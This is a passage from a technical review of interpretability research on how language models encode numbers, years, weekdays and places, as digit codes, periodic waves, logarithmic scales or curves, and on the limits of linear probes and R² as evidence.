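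Inside the models, Li and colleagues selected neurons that respond more strongly to "Year" than to "Number" before the same digits. In several models, the average activity of these neurons was lowest near the reference year and rose with distance in both directions. In the best single layer of the largest Qwen model, activity followed the logarithm of the distance into the past with an R² of 0.76. They didn't alter these neurons, so it is unclear whether the ratings depend on them. Commercial and open embedding models also bunched years in the distant past and in the far future, which suggests that some of the pattern comes directly from the text. That would fit the efficient-coding argument, because people write more about recent years, but there may also be too little text about the year 2400 to distinguish it from 2410.

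Evidence from people and works is harder to reconcile with this view. AlQuabeh and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the birth years of celebrities and found strong compression in the opposite direction, with later groups of years closer together. If their four groups contained equal numbers of people, this could reflect how many celebrities were born recently, because later groups would then cover fewer years. Modell searched for the function of release date that a linear formula predicts best in Llama-2-7B, and found one very close to the year itself. On a logarithmic scale of years before 2025, the 2010s would take up nearly eight times as much room as the 1950s, and his method should have detected that difference. Llama-2-7B may be too small to show the effect, or a song's title may not lead a model to place its date relative to the present.

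## The view that numbers are stored as digits and periodic codes

Readers work out the size of 347 from its three digits and their places. A language model could also handle digits separately, as people do when they add on paper, without forming a single quantity that rises steadily from 0 to 999. On this view, when a probe outputs 347, the regression has combined parts that the model keeps separate into a magnitude.

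### How tokenizers split a number

A model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines which pieces of a number the model receives. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes three schemes for splitting numbers.

| Scheme | Models | 8302080 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces that are frequent in text | GPT-3, Claude 2.1 | irregular pieces |
| Single digits | Llama-2, Mistral-7B | 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 |
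| Groups of three from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 830 208 0 |

The first scheme is irregular, because 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. Groups of three are more regular, but a digit's place value then depends on the length of the number, as *IGC* (2025) points out for Llama 3.1, which also uses them. The token "830" means 830 when it stands alone and 8,300,000 at the start of 8302080. Its value depends on the tokens that follow, so, as with names, the model can represent the whole value only at the last token.

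The way digits are grouped into tokens affects arithmetic. Singh and Strouse asked GPT-3.5 to add numbers with seven to nine digits. Adding commas, which force the groups to line up from the right, raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8% right when the answer had more digits than either number. Almost all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Such a regular error suggests that the model uses a procedure that works on tokens rather than an approximate sense of size.

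*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that activations are warped where numbers gain a digit, as between 9 and 10, and that a change in written form is enough to cause this warping even if the number of tokens stays the same.

### How a linear probe recovers a value from digits

Suppose a model had one direction for each digit in each place, thirty in all, at right angles to one another. The activation for 347 would be

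$$h(347) = a_3 + b_4 + c_7 + r$$

Here $a_3$ means "the hundreds digit is 3", $b_4$ and $c_7$ do the same for the tens and units, and $r$ is everything else. A linear probe can give each direction the value of its digit:

$$w = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,(100\,a_d + 10\,b_d + c_d), \qquad w\cdot h(347) = 3\cdot 100 + 4\cdot 10 + 7 = 347$$

This assumes that $r$ has no component along $w$. The probe would also predict held-out numbers exactly, with an R² of 1 on a random split, because every digit appears in every place among the training numbers. Yet the activations would not form a number line. The distance between two of them would depend only on how many digits differ, so 347 would be as close to 947 as to 348, and closer to both than to 350. The regression would supply the number line, as it supplied the map for the imaginary model with a separate direction for each country.

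Testing a probe on a held-out block of numbers would help show whether the model stores digits or has a true magnitude direction. If it stores digits, a probe fitted to 0–899 would have no training examples containing $a_9$ and would underestimate 947 by hundreds. If it has a magnitude direction, the probe could extrapolate past 899.

### Mistakes that follow digits

The two kinds of code should also produce different errors. Noise in a digit code can turn one digit into another, so that 347 becomes 947 or 327, while in a magnitude code it moves the value a little, to 350 or 344.

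R² is a poor guide to which of these is happening. On the numbers 0 to 999, a probe that gets every digit right except for misreading the hundreds digit at random 5% of the time would have an R² of 0.89 and return the exact number 95% of the time. A probe whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 would have a higher R², 0.999, but return the exact number only 4% of the time.

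Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for these patterns in the answers of Llama 3 8B. They gave it 5,000 problems, each adding seven numbers with a sum below 1,000, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers to add, about 80% of wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and it was often not the last one. GPT-4o made similar mistakes when it had 15 numbers to add.

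Errors in sums are weak evidence about how a model represents numbers, since a missed carry also makes an answer wrong by 10 or 100. Their second task avoids this problem by asking which of two numbers is larger, using every pair below 1,000 that differs in only one digit. If the model compared magnitudes, 121 and 921 should be much easier to compare than 121 and 122. But it got 6% of pairs wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed.

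### Digits on a circle

Levy and Geva then fitted probes to the last-token activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B for the numbers up to 2,000, holding out 200 of them. For each digit $t$, two linear formulas predicted a point on a circle:

$$\text{circle}(t) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

The digits sit 36 degrees apart on a circle, with 9 next to 0. The researchers read each digit by rounding the angle of the predicted point. Averaged over all but the first few layers, the probes got every digit of a held-out number right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In Mistral's best layer, they made no mistakes. Probes for other bases mostly stayed below 20%, although base 5 did somewhat better. Llama 3 has a single token for each number below 1,000, so its tokenizer doesn't force it to use base 10.

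To test whether a probe could read the whole value, they treated the number as one digit in base 2,000. The probe succeeded less than 1% of the time, and they conclude that the model represents digits rather than values. But 2,000 points on a circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so this probe had to be 200 times as precise as a digit probe. A probe that was always within 1% of the true value would have an R² close to 1 and still fail this test nearly every time. The failure shows that the probe can't read an exact value directly, but the model may still represent a rough magnitude. Their comparison of base 10 with other bases is sounder, because reading a digit in base 9 or 11 takes about the same precision as reading one in base 10.

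The probes also worked to some extent on numbers they had not been fitted to. For the words "zero" to "fifty", they were right 69% of the time at the best layer.

To find out whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva reversed an activation's components along a probe's two directions. This moves a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 to it modulo 10, so changing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. They did this at layer 3 for every digit of every number below 1,000, using prompts such as "375 + 0 =". The model gave exactly the intended answer 10 to 15% of the time and a close one about half the time. Shifting the activation along a linear value direction produced the intended answer less than 1% of the time.

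So the digit directions do affect the answer, but most attempts did not change it as intended. Levy and Geva also had to enlarge the reversed components 19-fold, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, which takes the activations far from any that occur naturally. They acknowledge that the model may also represent the number in other ways.

### Repeating waves

The circle for the units digit is one case of a more general code. For a period $T$, a periodic code represents the number $n$ as

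$$p_T(n) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

With $T = 10$, the numbers 7, 17 and 347 map to the same point, and with $T = 100$, 47 and 347 share a point. Several periods together work like the hands of a clock. A long wave places 347 near 350, and a short one shows that it ends in 7. Levy and Geva's circle for the tens digit differs slightly from a wave of period 100, because it puts 340 to 349 on one point while the wave spreads them out.

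Kadlčík and colleagues built a probe for this shape and applied it to input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before its first layer. They used Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which have one token for each number from 0 to 999. The probe describes each of these thousand candidates by waves of many periods and picks the one that best matches the embedding. On numbers left out of the fitting, it was almost always exactly right, and in nearly every model it beat probes based on binary digits, a linear formula and a logarithmic formula. In the smallest Llama 3 model, it missed only 0, 4, 977 and 999.

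They take this to contradict Zhu and colleagues' claim that models encode numbers linearly. But they counted an answer as correct only if it rounded to the exact number, so a linear probe that was always off by one would have scored zero. The result shows how precise the embeddings are without ruling out a magnitude direction.

The same study also links misread embeddings to wrong sums, with mixed results. Numbers that the probe misread were involved in 41% of one OLMo model's addition errors, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how many numbers the probe misread. In the smallest Llama 3, 4.6% of addition errors involved a misread number, roughly ten times the share expected by chance. For subtraction, the share was 0.4%, no more than chance. Adjusting the four embeddings to fit the wave pattern reduced the error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%.

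In a follow-up paper, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues studied how far the code carries over between models and layers. Comparing embeddings directly, they found that different models arrange numbers in similar ways and share the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it is the largest count for which the models agree perfectly. They left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, which excluded OLMo 2 32B, the one clear exception in the earlier study. Its embeddings look much less like waves, yet it gets only 0.05% of additions wrong.

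They did not test a probe fitted to one model on another model, but they did test probes across layers. In six models, a probe fitted to all layers except one was close to 100% accurate on the omitted layer, unless that layer was the first or last. In one small Llama model, probes fitted to numbers in real text also worked on bare sums, but probes fitted to bare sums did poorly on real text. Most studies of number probes use artificial prompts, so their probes may also do poorly on real text.

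Štefánik and colleagues tried to read the earlier three-digit groups of a multi-token number from the activation at its last token. They recovered the second-to-last group 99% of the time, but accuracy fell quickly in numbers of more than three tokens. A last-token probe may therefore have access to only some of the digits of a very long number.

### Waves without a usable code

A periodic pattern does not by itself show that a model has learned how numbers work. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including GloVe word vectors. The peaks appear even in a count of how often each number occurs in text.

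They then trained networks on identical text and tested whether a linear probe could tell which numbers share a last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer's embeddings scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance even though its wave of period 10 was stronger. The wave's strength depends on how far apart the average embeddings for each last digit are, but a probe also works only if the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit are close to their average. In the LSTM, these embeddings were so scattered that the groups overlapped.

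Even with a usable code, a model can get arithmetic wrong. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), extra training made the last digit of a sum easy to decode, but the model still failed to add longer numbers.

Newer models may also rely less on waves. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) had to swap the activations of two sums along 22 directions in Google's Gemma 4 12B to swap their answers. The 11 most wave-like directions produced only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

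Nine of the 22 dimensions separate the digits that the model could output next. The other 13 still contain information about the number. When two answers shared a first digit, swapping these 13 left that digit unchanged but changed the second to match the other answer 78% of the time. Juan and colleagues conclude that the model forms an abstract number and then writes it out digit by digit. However, the answers they tested never exceed 99, so only the second digit remains once the first is fixed. A model that stored the second digit for later would give the same result.

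### Similar strings and similar sizes

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky, Griffiths and Sucholutsky studied the mixture of digits and size through models' answers. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then predicted the ratings from logarithmic distance and from edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one numeral into the other. By edit distance, 347 is closer to 947 (one change) than to 350 (two changes).

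| How the prompt presented the numbers | Both distances, R² | Logarithmic only | Edit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Labelled as integers | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Labelled as strings of text | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Averaged over the six models, size explains most of the pattern when there is no label, and edit distance adds about 0.12 to what size explains. Labels change how much each contributes but never eliminate either contribution.

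They also fitted two linear probes to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it compared numbers. One predicted logarithmic distance, with a correlation of 0.92 between predicted and actual values, and the other predicted edit distance, with a correlation of 0.65. The model therefore has both kinds of information available when it gives a rating.

Models sometimes choose a number with similar digits over one that is closer in value. Marjieh and colleagues asked models to choose between test tubes with 685 and 791 parts per million of a chemical when the target was 785. Llama-3.1-8B picked the tube with the more similar digits in 37% of such problems, and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, Llama's rate rose to 47%, which is close to chance, so some of these errors may not come from a preference for similar strings.

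### Magnitude across notations

If models stored only digits, a probe should struggle with numbers written in different ways, such as 570 and 5.7 × 10², which have the same value but different digit positions. Yuchi, Du and Eisner tested this in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, the best reply to the digit view. They gave seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" and fitted ridge regressions to predict the base-2 logarithm of each numeral's value from its last token. For Mistral-7B, one probe for both notations reached an R² above 0.998, with a median error of 2.3%.

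That R² is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with Zhu and colleagues' probes, the number of digits alone could give about 0.99, and adding the first digit could give 0.9997. In scientific notation, the exponent gives the number of digits directly. The median error is better evidence, since a probe that used only the number of digits and the first digit would usually be off by several percent.

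It is also doubtful that the two notations share a magnitude direction. A probe fitted to ordinary decimals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted to scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. Regression can combine separate directions for the two notations, just as it could combine separate latitude directions for cities and lakes. On numbers from real scientific papers, the R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the model may use different parts of the activation to represent numbers with different roles.

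With one worked example in the prompt, the models chose the larger number in the comparison questions only 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But a linear classifier fitted to the activations at the end of the question was right 94 to 99% of the time. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

Part of this gap comes from the prompt. Llama-2-7B always chose the position that held the correct answer in the worked example, so its 51% accuracy does not measure how well it judges size. The classifier was also trained on 8,000 questions, while the models saw only one example. After fine-tuning on the same kind of questions, the models averaged 92%, which closes most of the gap. The activations held the needed information, but the models did not use it without further training.

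Two results suggest that the models don't simply compare two stored magnitudes. When the numbers differed by less than about 15%, the magnitude probe's outputs were too noisy to rank them, but the classifier could often still rank them in four of the models. Yuchi and colleagues also found that adding the classifier's error to the fine-tuning objective raised average accuracy to 95%, while adding the magnitude probe's error brought no improvement.

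### What R² shows under each code

We can calculate a linear probe's score on the numbers 0 to 999 for idealised activations that contain only one code.

| What the activation contains | R² | Distance between two activations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate labels for all three digits | 1.00 | depends on how many digits differ |
| A label for the hundreds digit only | 0.99 | the same for any two different hundreds |
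| Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 | 0.0001 at most | depends on the last digits |
| One wave with a period of 2,000 | 0.99 | grows with the difference, but more slowly when it is large |
| The exact logarithm, from 1 upwards | 0.76 | depends on the ratio |

The hundreds digit accounts for 99% of the variance and the units digit for about 0.01%. An R² of 0.99 therefore shows that a probe can find the leading digit or something equivalent, such as a long wave. It is almost no evidence of whether the probe can distinguish 347 from 348, and the short waves that make exact arithmetic possible hardly affect R².

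Real models probably combine several of these codes. Cacioli calls Levy and Geva's result the most significant threat to taking magnitude geometry at face value. But the distances he measured followed the logarithm far better than the number of digits, and separate digit labels would not produce that pattern. Levy and Geva's probes recover digits more precisely than any magnitude probe so far. A model that stores a rough magnitude alongside exact digits would fit both findings. A linear probe for the value would then draw on both codes without showing how much each contributed.

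## The view that distances are kept along curves

On the curve view, language models lay out many quantities along curves, and distances along each curve preserve the intervals between values. For example, a wave with a period of 2,000 places the numbers from 0 to 999 halfway round a circle. Consecutive numbers are equally spaced along this semicircle, but the straight line from 0 to 999 is much shorter than the distance along the curve.

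### Chords, arcs and a linear probe

On a circle of radius 1, two points separated by an angle $\theta$ (in radians) are $\theta$ apart along the arc and $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart along the chord, the straight line between them. Tripling the angle from 60° to 180° triples the arc, from 1.05 to 3.14, but only doubles the chord, from 1 to 2.

A linear probe can't follow the bend. Suppose the years 1900 to 2000 lie evenly on a semicircle, so that the activation is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ with $\theta$ running from 0 to $\pi$. The linear probe with the smallest squared error is

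$$\hat y = 1950 - 40.5\cos\theta$$

The probe has an R² of 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of 1, so it preserves the order of the years perfectly. But it distorts the intervals between them, even though the activations are evenly spaced along the curve. Its outputs for 1900 and 1910 are only 2 years apart, while those for 1945 and 1955 are 13 years apart.

On a full circle, a linear probe loses the order as well. If the days, numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, are evenly spaced around a circle, the best linear probe has an R² of 0.66. It returns 2.0, 0.8, 1.2, 3.0, 4.8, 5.2 and 4.0, which puts Monday after Wednesday.

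*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests why a model might represent a quantity along a curve. The next layer reads activations largely through linear operations. When the values of $z$ lie on a straight line, a linear operation can compute only $az + b$ from them. When they lie on a curve that bends through more dimensions, it can also compute $z^2$, or approximate whether a year is in the 1960s.

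### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one direction. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary vectors and plotted the part of the activations that each group accounted for. The weekdays and the months each lay in order around a circle in both models, and so did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

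To see whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of the 49 weekday problems and 143 of the 144 month problems, and Mistral solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

They then fitted a circular probe, like the one for digits but with 7 or 12 positions, to the five main directions of variation. They moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mostly on the point's angle.

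### Whether anything lies between Monday and Tuesday

Distance along a curve means little if the model never uses the parts of the curve between the known points. Engels and colleagues noted that the days of the week form seven clusters with nothing between them. They then gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday", which moved the activation towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday", which moved it towards Wednesday. They concluded that the circle represents time as continuous.

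Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the hour of the day moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as the hour did.

They also gave the model sentences that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model encodes the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

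Sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than along it, so uncertainty doesn't fill the gaps between days either. In excerpts from web pages, the context shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

Weekdays are vulnerable to this criticism because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuous quantities such as colour for later work. Their results also preserve the distances between days fairly well. Evenly spaced neighbours would be 51° apart, and the range in their results is 44° to 60°.

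### When similarity encodes distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues worked out a condition under which a curve keeps distances. Let $\phi(z)$ be the part of the activation that represents the value $z$, scaled to length 1, and let $d$ be the true distance between two values. The condition is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity depends only on how far apart they are:

$$\cos\big(\phi(z), \phi(z')\big) = g(d^2), \qquad g(0) = 1, \quad g'(0) < 0$$

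For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so for small $d$

$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

Each short step along the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the true step. The length along the curve is the sum of these steps, so it is proportional to the true distance however the curve bends. On the semicircle, the similarity is $\cos d$, so $g'(0)$ is −½, the factor is 1, and the arc length equals the angle.

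The strictest requirement is that $g$ be the same everywhere, so the activations for 1910 and 1911 must be exactly as similar as those for 1990 and 1991.

Modell and colleagues tested this on GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, after using a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part about years. To measure distance along the curve, they linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and took the shortest route through the links. Ranking the activations by their distance from 1900 gave almost perfect chronological order, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99. The years were not equally spaced, as recent years were further apart. Distances along the curve fit the scale $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out, with a correlation of 0.99.

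That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If the curve followed the logarithmic scale exactly, distances along it would still correlate at 0.93 with plain differences in years. The evidence for the logarithmic scale is therefore the gap between 0.93 and 0.99, along with a visible bend in the plot for calendar years. The measurement is also fragile because, as Modell and colleagues say, one false link between distant parts of the curve creates a shortcut that can ruin the estimated distances, so researchers often have to remove links by hand.

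The same method supported the idea that an OpenAI embedding model represents calendar dates on a circle, with a correlation of 0.97. Support for a circle of colours was weaker.

Modell's later probe for release dates in Llama-2-7B combines curves and straight lines. It describes the curve as

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

Each $f_k$ is a function that a linear formula can predict, and each $u_k$ is the direction that encodes it. On the semicircle, the best-predicted function would be $\cos\theta$, which bunches values at the ends. In Llama-2-7B, the best-predicted function was nearly the year itself. The curve must then resemble a spiral staircase, which turns as it climbs but rises by the same amount with every step. A linear probe that measures only the height preserves intervals, even though straight-line distances between the activations don't.

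### Testing a shape chosen in advance

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step method for comparing several shapes on the same activations.

1. Choose a candidate shape, such as a line, a semicircle, a circle or a set of equally distant clusters.
2. Compute the distance $d_{ij}$ that the shape implies for each pair of items. With dates scaled to run from 0 to 1 over the year, a circle implies $2\sin(\pi\min(\delta, 1-\delta))$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two dates. Classical multidimensional scaling then turns the table of distances into target points, usually in three dimensions.
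3. Fit a ridge regression $W$ from the activations $x_i$ to the target points.
4. On held-out items, measure how far the projected distances are from the ideal ones:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|Wx_i - Wx_j\| - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

Tiblias and colleagues report $-\log S$, where $S$ is the stress, so a higher score means a better fit. Step 3 makes the method an ordinary regression probe with a curved target.

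They applied it to short puzzles about three people, such as working out which was born first. Calendar dates fitted a circle best. Twentieth-century events, such as "the day Pius X became Pope", fitted a semicircle best, and durations fitted a logarithmic line.

For places, the prompts said where three people live and asked who lives closest to one of them. The candidates were a flat map of latitude and longitude, a cylinder, a sphere and geodesic distance. The last two describe the same globe, but the sphere uses chords, which are straight lines through the Earth, while geodesic distance follows the surface. If activations lie on a sphere, straight-line distances between them should match the chords, so the curve view predicts that the sphere will fit best.

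The sphere scored highest in all three models, with geodesic distance second. The margin was 0.16 to 0.18, which means about 15% less stress. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sphere scored 2.285 and the geodesic candidate 2.118. These scores correspond to typical errors of 32% and 35% relative to the size of the distances, and the worst candidate's error is 38%. All four candidates are rough fits. Tiblias and colleagues give no error bars for the cities.

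The score is also biased towards some shapes. We can calculate what a useless layout, with every pair of items equally far apart, would score for items spread evenly over each shape, and compare this with Llama-3.2-3B's results.

| Candidate | Every pair equally far apart | Llama-3.2-3B, dates | Llama-3.2-3B, events | Llama-3.2-3B, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.10 | 1.85 | 1.81 | – |
| Semicircle | 1.27 | 2.15 | 1.99 | – |
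| Circle | 1.66 | 2.27 | 1.71 | – |
| Geodesic distance | 1.84 | – | – | 2.12 |
| Sphere | 2.20 | – | – | 2.29 |

The useless layout scores 0.36 higher on the sphere than on geodesic distance, which is twice the sphere's actual lead. For events, the semicircle scores 0.18 higher than the line, about the same as its baseline advantage of 0.17. These baselines are only illustrative, because cities aren't spread evenly and no projection into three dimensions can make every pair equally distant. A higher baseline also doesn't guarantee a higher score, since the circle has a large baseline advantage on events and still scores below the line. But small differences in this score are weak evidence about which shape a model uses.

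Tiblias and colleagues warn that the shapes' scores are often close. To distinguish between the shapes, they resampled the data 500 times and found a statistically significant best-scoring shape for nearly every temporal task. Resampling can show that a small difference is consistent on the same data, but not that the difference reflects the model's geometry more than it reflects the scoring formula.

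The candidates also included clusters for the temporal tasks but not for the cities, so the result doesn't compare a globe with a set of countries. The regression could build a sphere from country directions, just as an ordinary probe could build a flat map. The three models answered the question about the nearest person correctly 49 to 55% of the time, and guessing between the other two people would give 50%, so whatever the activations encode about the cities didn't help the models much to compare distances.

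### Averages can form a line when tokens do not

Many plots of curves in activation space show one average per value, which can make the activations look tidier than they are. Suppose the averages for neighbouring values are 1 unit apart, and single tokens scatter around their average by 5 units. An average of 400 tokens scatters by 5/√400, or 0.25 units. The averages would form a neat line even though the tokens for neighbouring values would overlap almost completely.

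Bassi and Tomar studied the size of numbers, the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, and the rows and columns of tables in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For each quantity, they averaged the activations for each value and counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variance among the averages. Bracket depth and table columns needed one direction, indentation two or three, table rows one to four, and the size of numbers four or five.

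The warning applies to the bracket result. A classifier that picked one of eleven depths was right for 99% of the tokens it was trained on but only 53 to 57% of held-out ones. In the smaller Gemma model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction and depth 0 stands apart. Bassi and Tomar say this confirms a one-dimensional curve with an outlier, but a single outlier is enough to make one direction dominate the variance, even if the other depths have no orderly arrangement. Table columns are a more convincing case, since classifiers identified the column of a held-out token at least 98% of the time.

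They suggest that tidy curves appear when the model can get the value from the token itself, and that quantities that depend on meaning or on distant tokens have messier layouts. They base this on a handful of quantities. If it holds more widely, places and dates should have messy layouts, because a model has to recall them from a name.

### Counting the characters in a line

Bassi and Tomar were trying to generalise a result from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model has to count the characters already in the current line and work out whether the next word will fit. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths.

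Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the count on a curve in only a few dimensions. Families of sparse features divide the curve into stretches. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. A linear probe could recover an approximate count from these features, as it could recover latitude from Gurnee and Tegmark's conjectured mesh. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports features with the same hill-shaped responses in openly available models.

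Attention heads then "twist" the curve to compute the distance to the end of the line. A head compares vectors by their dot products, which are large when the vectors point in similar directions. If a head turns the curve so that a count of 70 lines up with a limit of 80, it responds most strongly when about ten characters are left.

This is better evidence for the curve view than the weekday circle is. The true count is known for every token, there are many values between the extremes, and the task requires the difference between two quantities. But the evidence comes from one narrow task, and a count the model builds up token by token may not resemble a year of death it retrieves from a name.

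### Whether a flexible enough shape can fit anything

A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points in any order, so drawing one through the averages for seven days or a hundred years doesn't show that they are in order. Gupta and colleagues tested the order without fitting a curve, by finding the shortest closed route through the seven weekday averages. It always follows calendar order, which is very unlikely to be luck because there are 360 possible routes.

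The claim that a model keeps distances along a curve is harder to defend, because any curve that doesn't cross itself keeps distances exactly if the scale is defined as position along the curve. The claim can be proved wrong only if the researcher fixes the scale beforehand. Modell and colleagues turned to $\log(2019 - \text{year})$ after calendar years had failed. They took 2019 from GPT-2's release and didn't tune it, and Li and colleagues later found a similar pattern around a reference year when they asked other models how similar two years are. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but a test on new activations with the scale fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

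Tiblias and colleagues checked the fitting method by shuffling the labels. Shuffling the dates lowered the circle's score from between 1.9 and 2.9 to between 0.8 and 1.0, so the method doesn't find circles everywhere. Shuffling the times of day lowered the scores at the end of the prompt by less than 0.5, and by only 0.07 in Qwen2.5-3B, so there was hardly any structure to find. They ran this control only on the best shape for each task and not on the cities, so it can't show how much of that shape's lead comes from the score being biased toward it.

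Held-out data also limits flexibility. Modell's functions of time are made of so many pieces that they could follow almost any pattern, but he penalises bending and stops adding functions once they no longer predict the test items. This protects against fitting noise, but it doesn't show that the curve is meaningful between known values, because a random split puts items from every year and region in the training set. A stricter test would fit the curve without songs from the 1950s, then check whether those songs fall in the right places on the part of the curve that covers that decade.

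## Whether probe outputs keep order and distance within countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the most serious doubt about their map, which is that a probe could draw it from a model that holds only a list of countries. They expect models to have a yes-or-no feature for each country, at nearly right angles to the others. Let $g_c$ be the direction (of length 1) that marks country $c$, and let $\bar y_c$ be that country's average latitude. The probe can then use the weights

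$$w = \sum_c \bar y_c\, g_c$$

For any place in country $c$, the probe outputs $\bar y_c$, so it puts every French town at the centre of France. It would score about 0.96 for latitude on a random split.

Two tests can detect a probe that gives the same output for every town in a country. The first checks whether the outputs keep the order of towns within a country. The second uses places in a country that was missing from training. Ridge regression puts no weight on a direction that no training item uses, so the probe would put all of these places at the same default point, near the middle of the training data. The five views imply different results on these tests.

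| View | Inside a group | A group missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear coordinates | order and distance both hold | lands near its true position |
| Names and word associations | weak order | lands near groups that people describe in similar words |
| Logarithmic scale | order holds, equal gaps become unequal | a linear probe goes wrong beyond the range it saw |
| Digits and waves | exact, if every digit occurred in training | large errors when a leading digit is new |
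| Curves | order holds along the curve | a linear probe goes wrong where the curve bends |

Most of the evidence is about places and years of death, so it bears mainly on the first two views.

### Leaving out a country or a century

Gurnee and Tegmark trained a series of probes, each with one block of data held out, and tested each probe on its held-out block. They again measured proximity error, the share of all predictions that fall closer to an item's true location than the prediction for that item does. The table gives the averages over all blocks for Llama-2-70B.

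| Dataset | Block | Block included in training | Block missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Art and entertainment | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error more than doubles for a missing country but hardly changes for a missing century. Larger models are not clearly better at placing missing countries, since the 7B model scores 0.170 and the 13B model 0.156.

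Gurnee and Tegmark call these results clearly better than random, which would score 0.5. But a probe that always answered with the middle of the dataset would also beat that, scoring about 0.38 if the items were evenly spread along a line and about 0.29 if they were evenly spread over a disc. These figures are only rough guides, because real places are less evenly spread. Still, 0.164 is far enough below 0.29 that the model is unlikely to have only country features. The score for a missing New York borough, 0.433, is worse than a constant guess would get on a disc.

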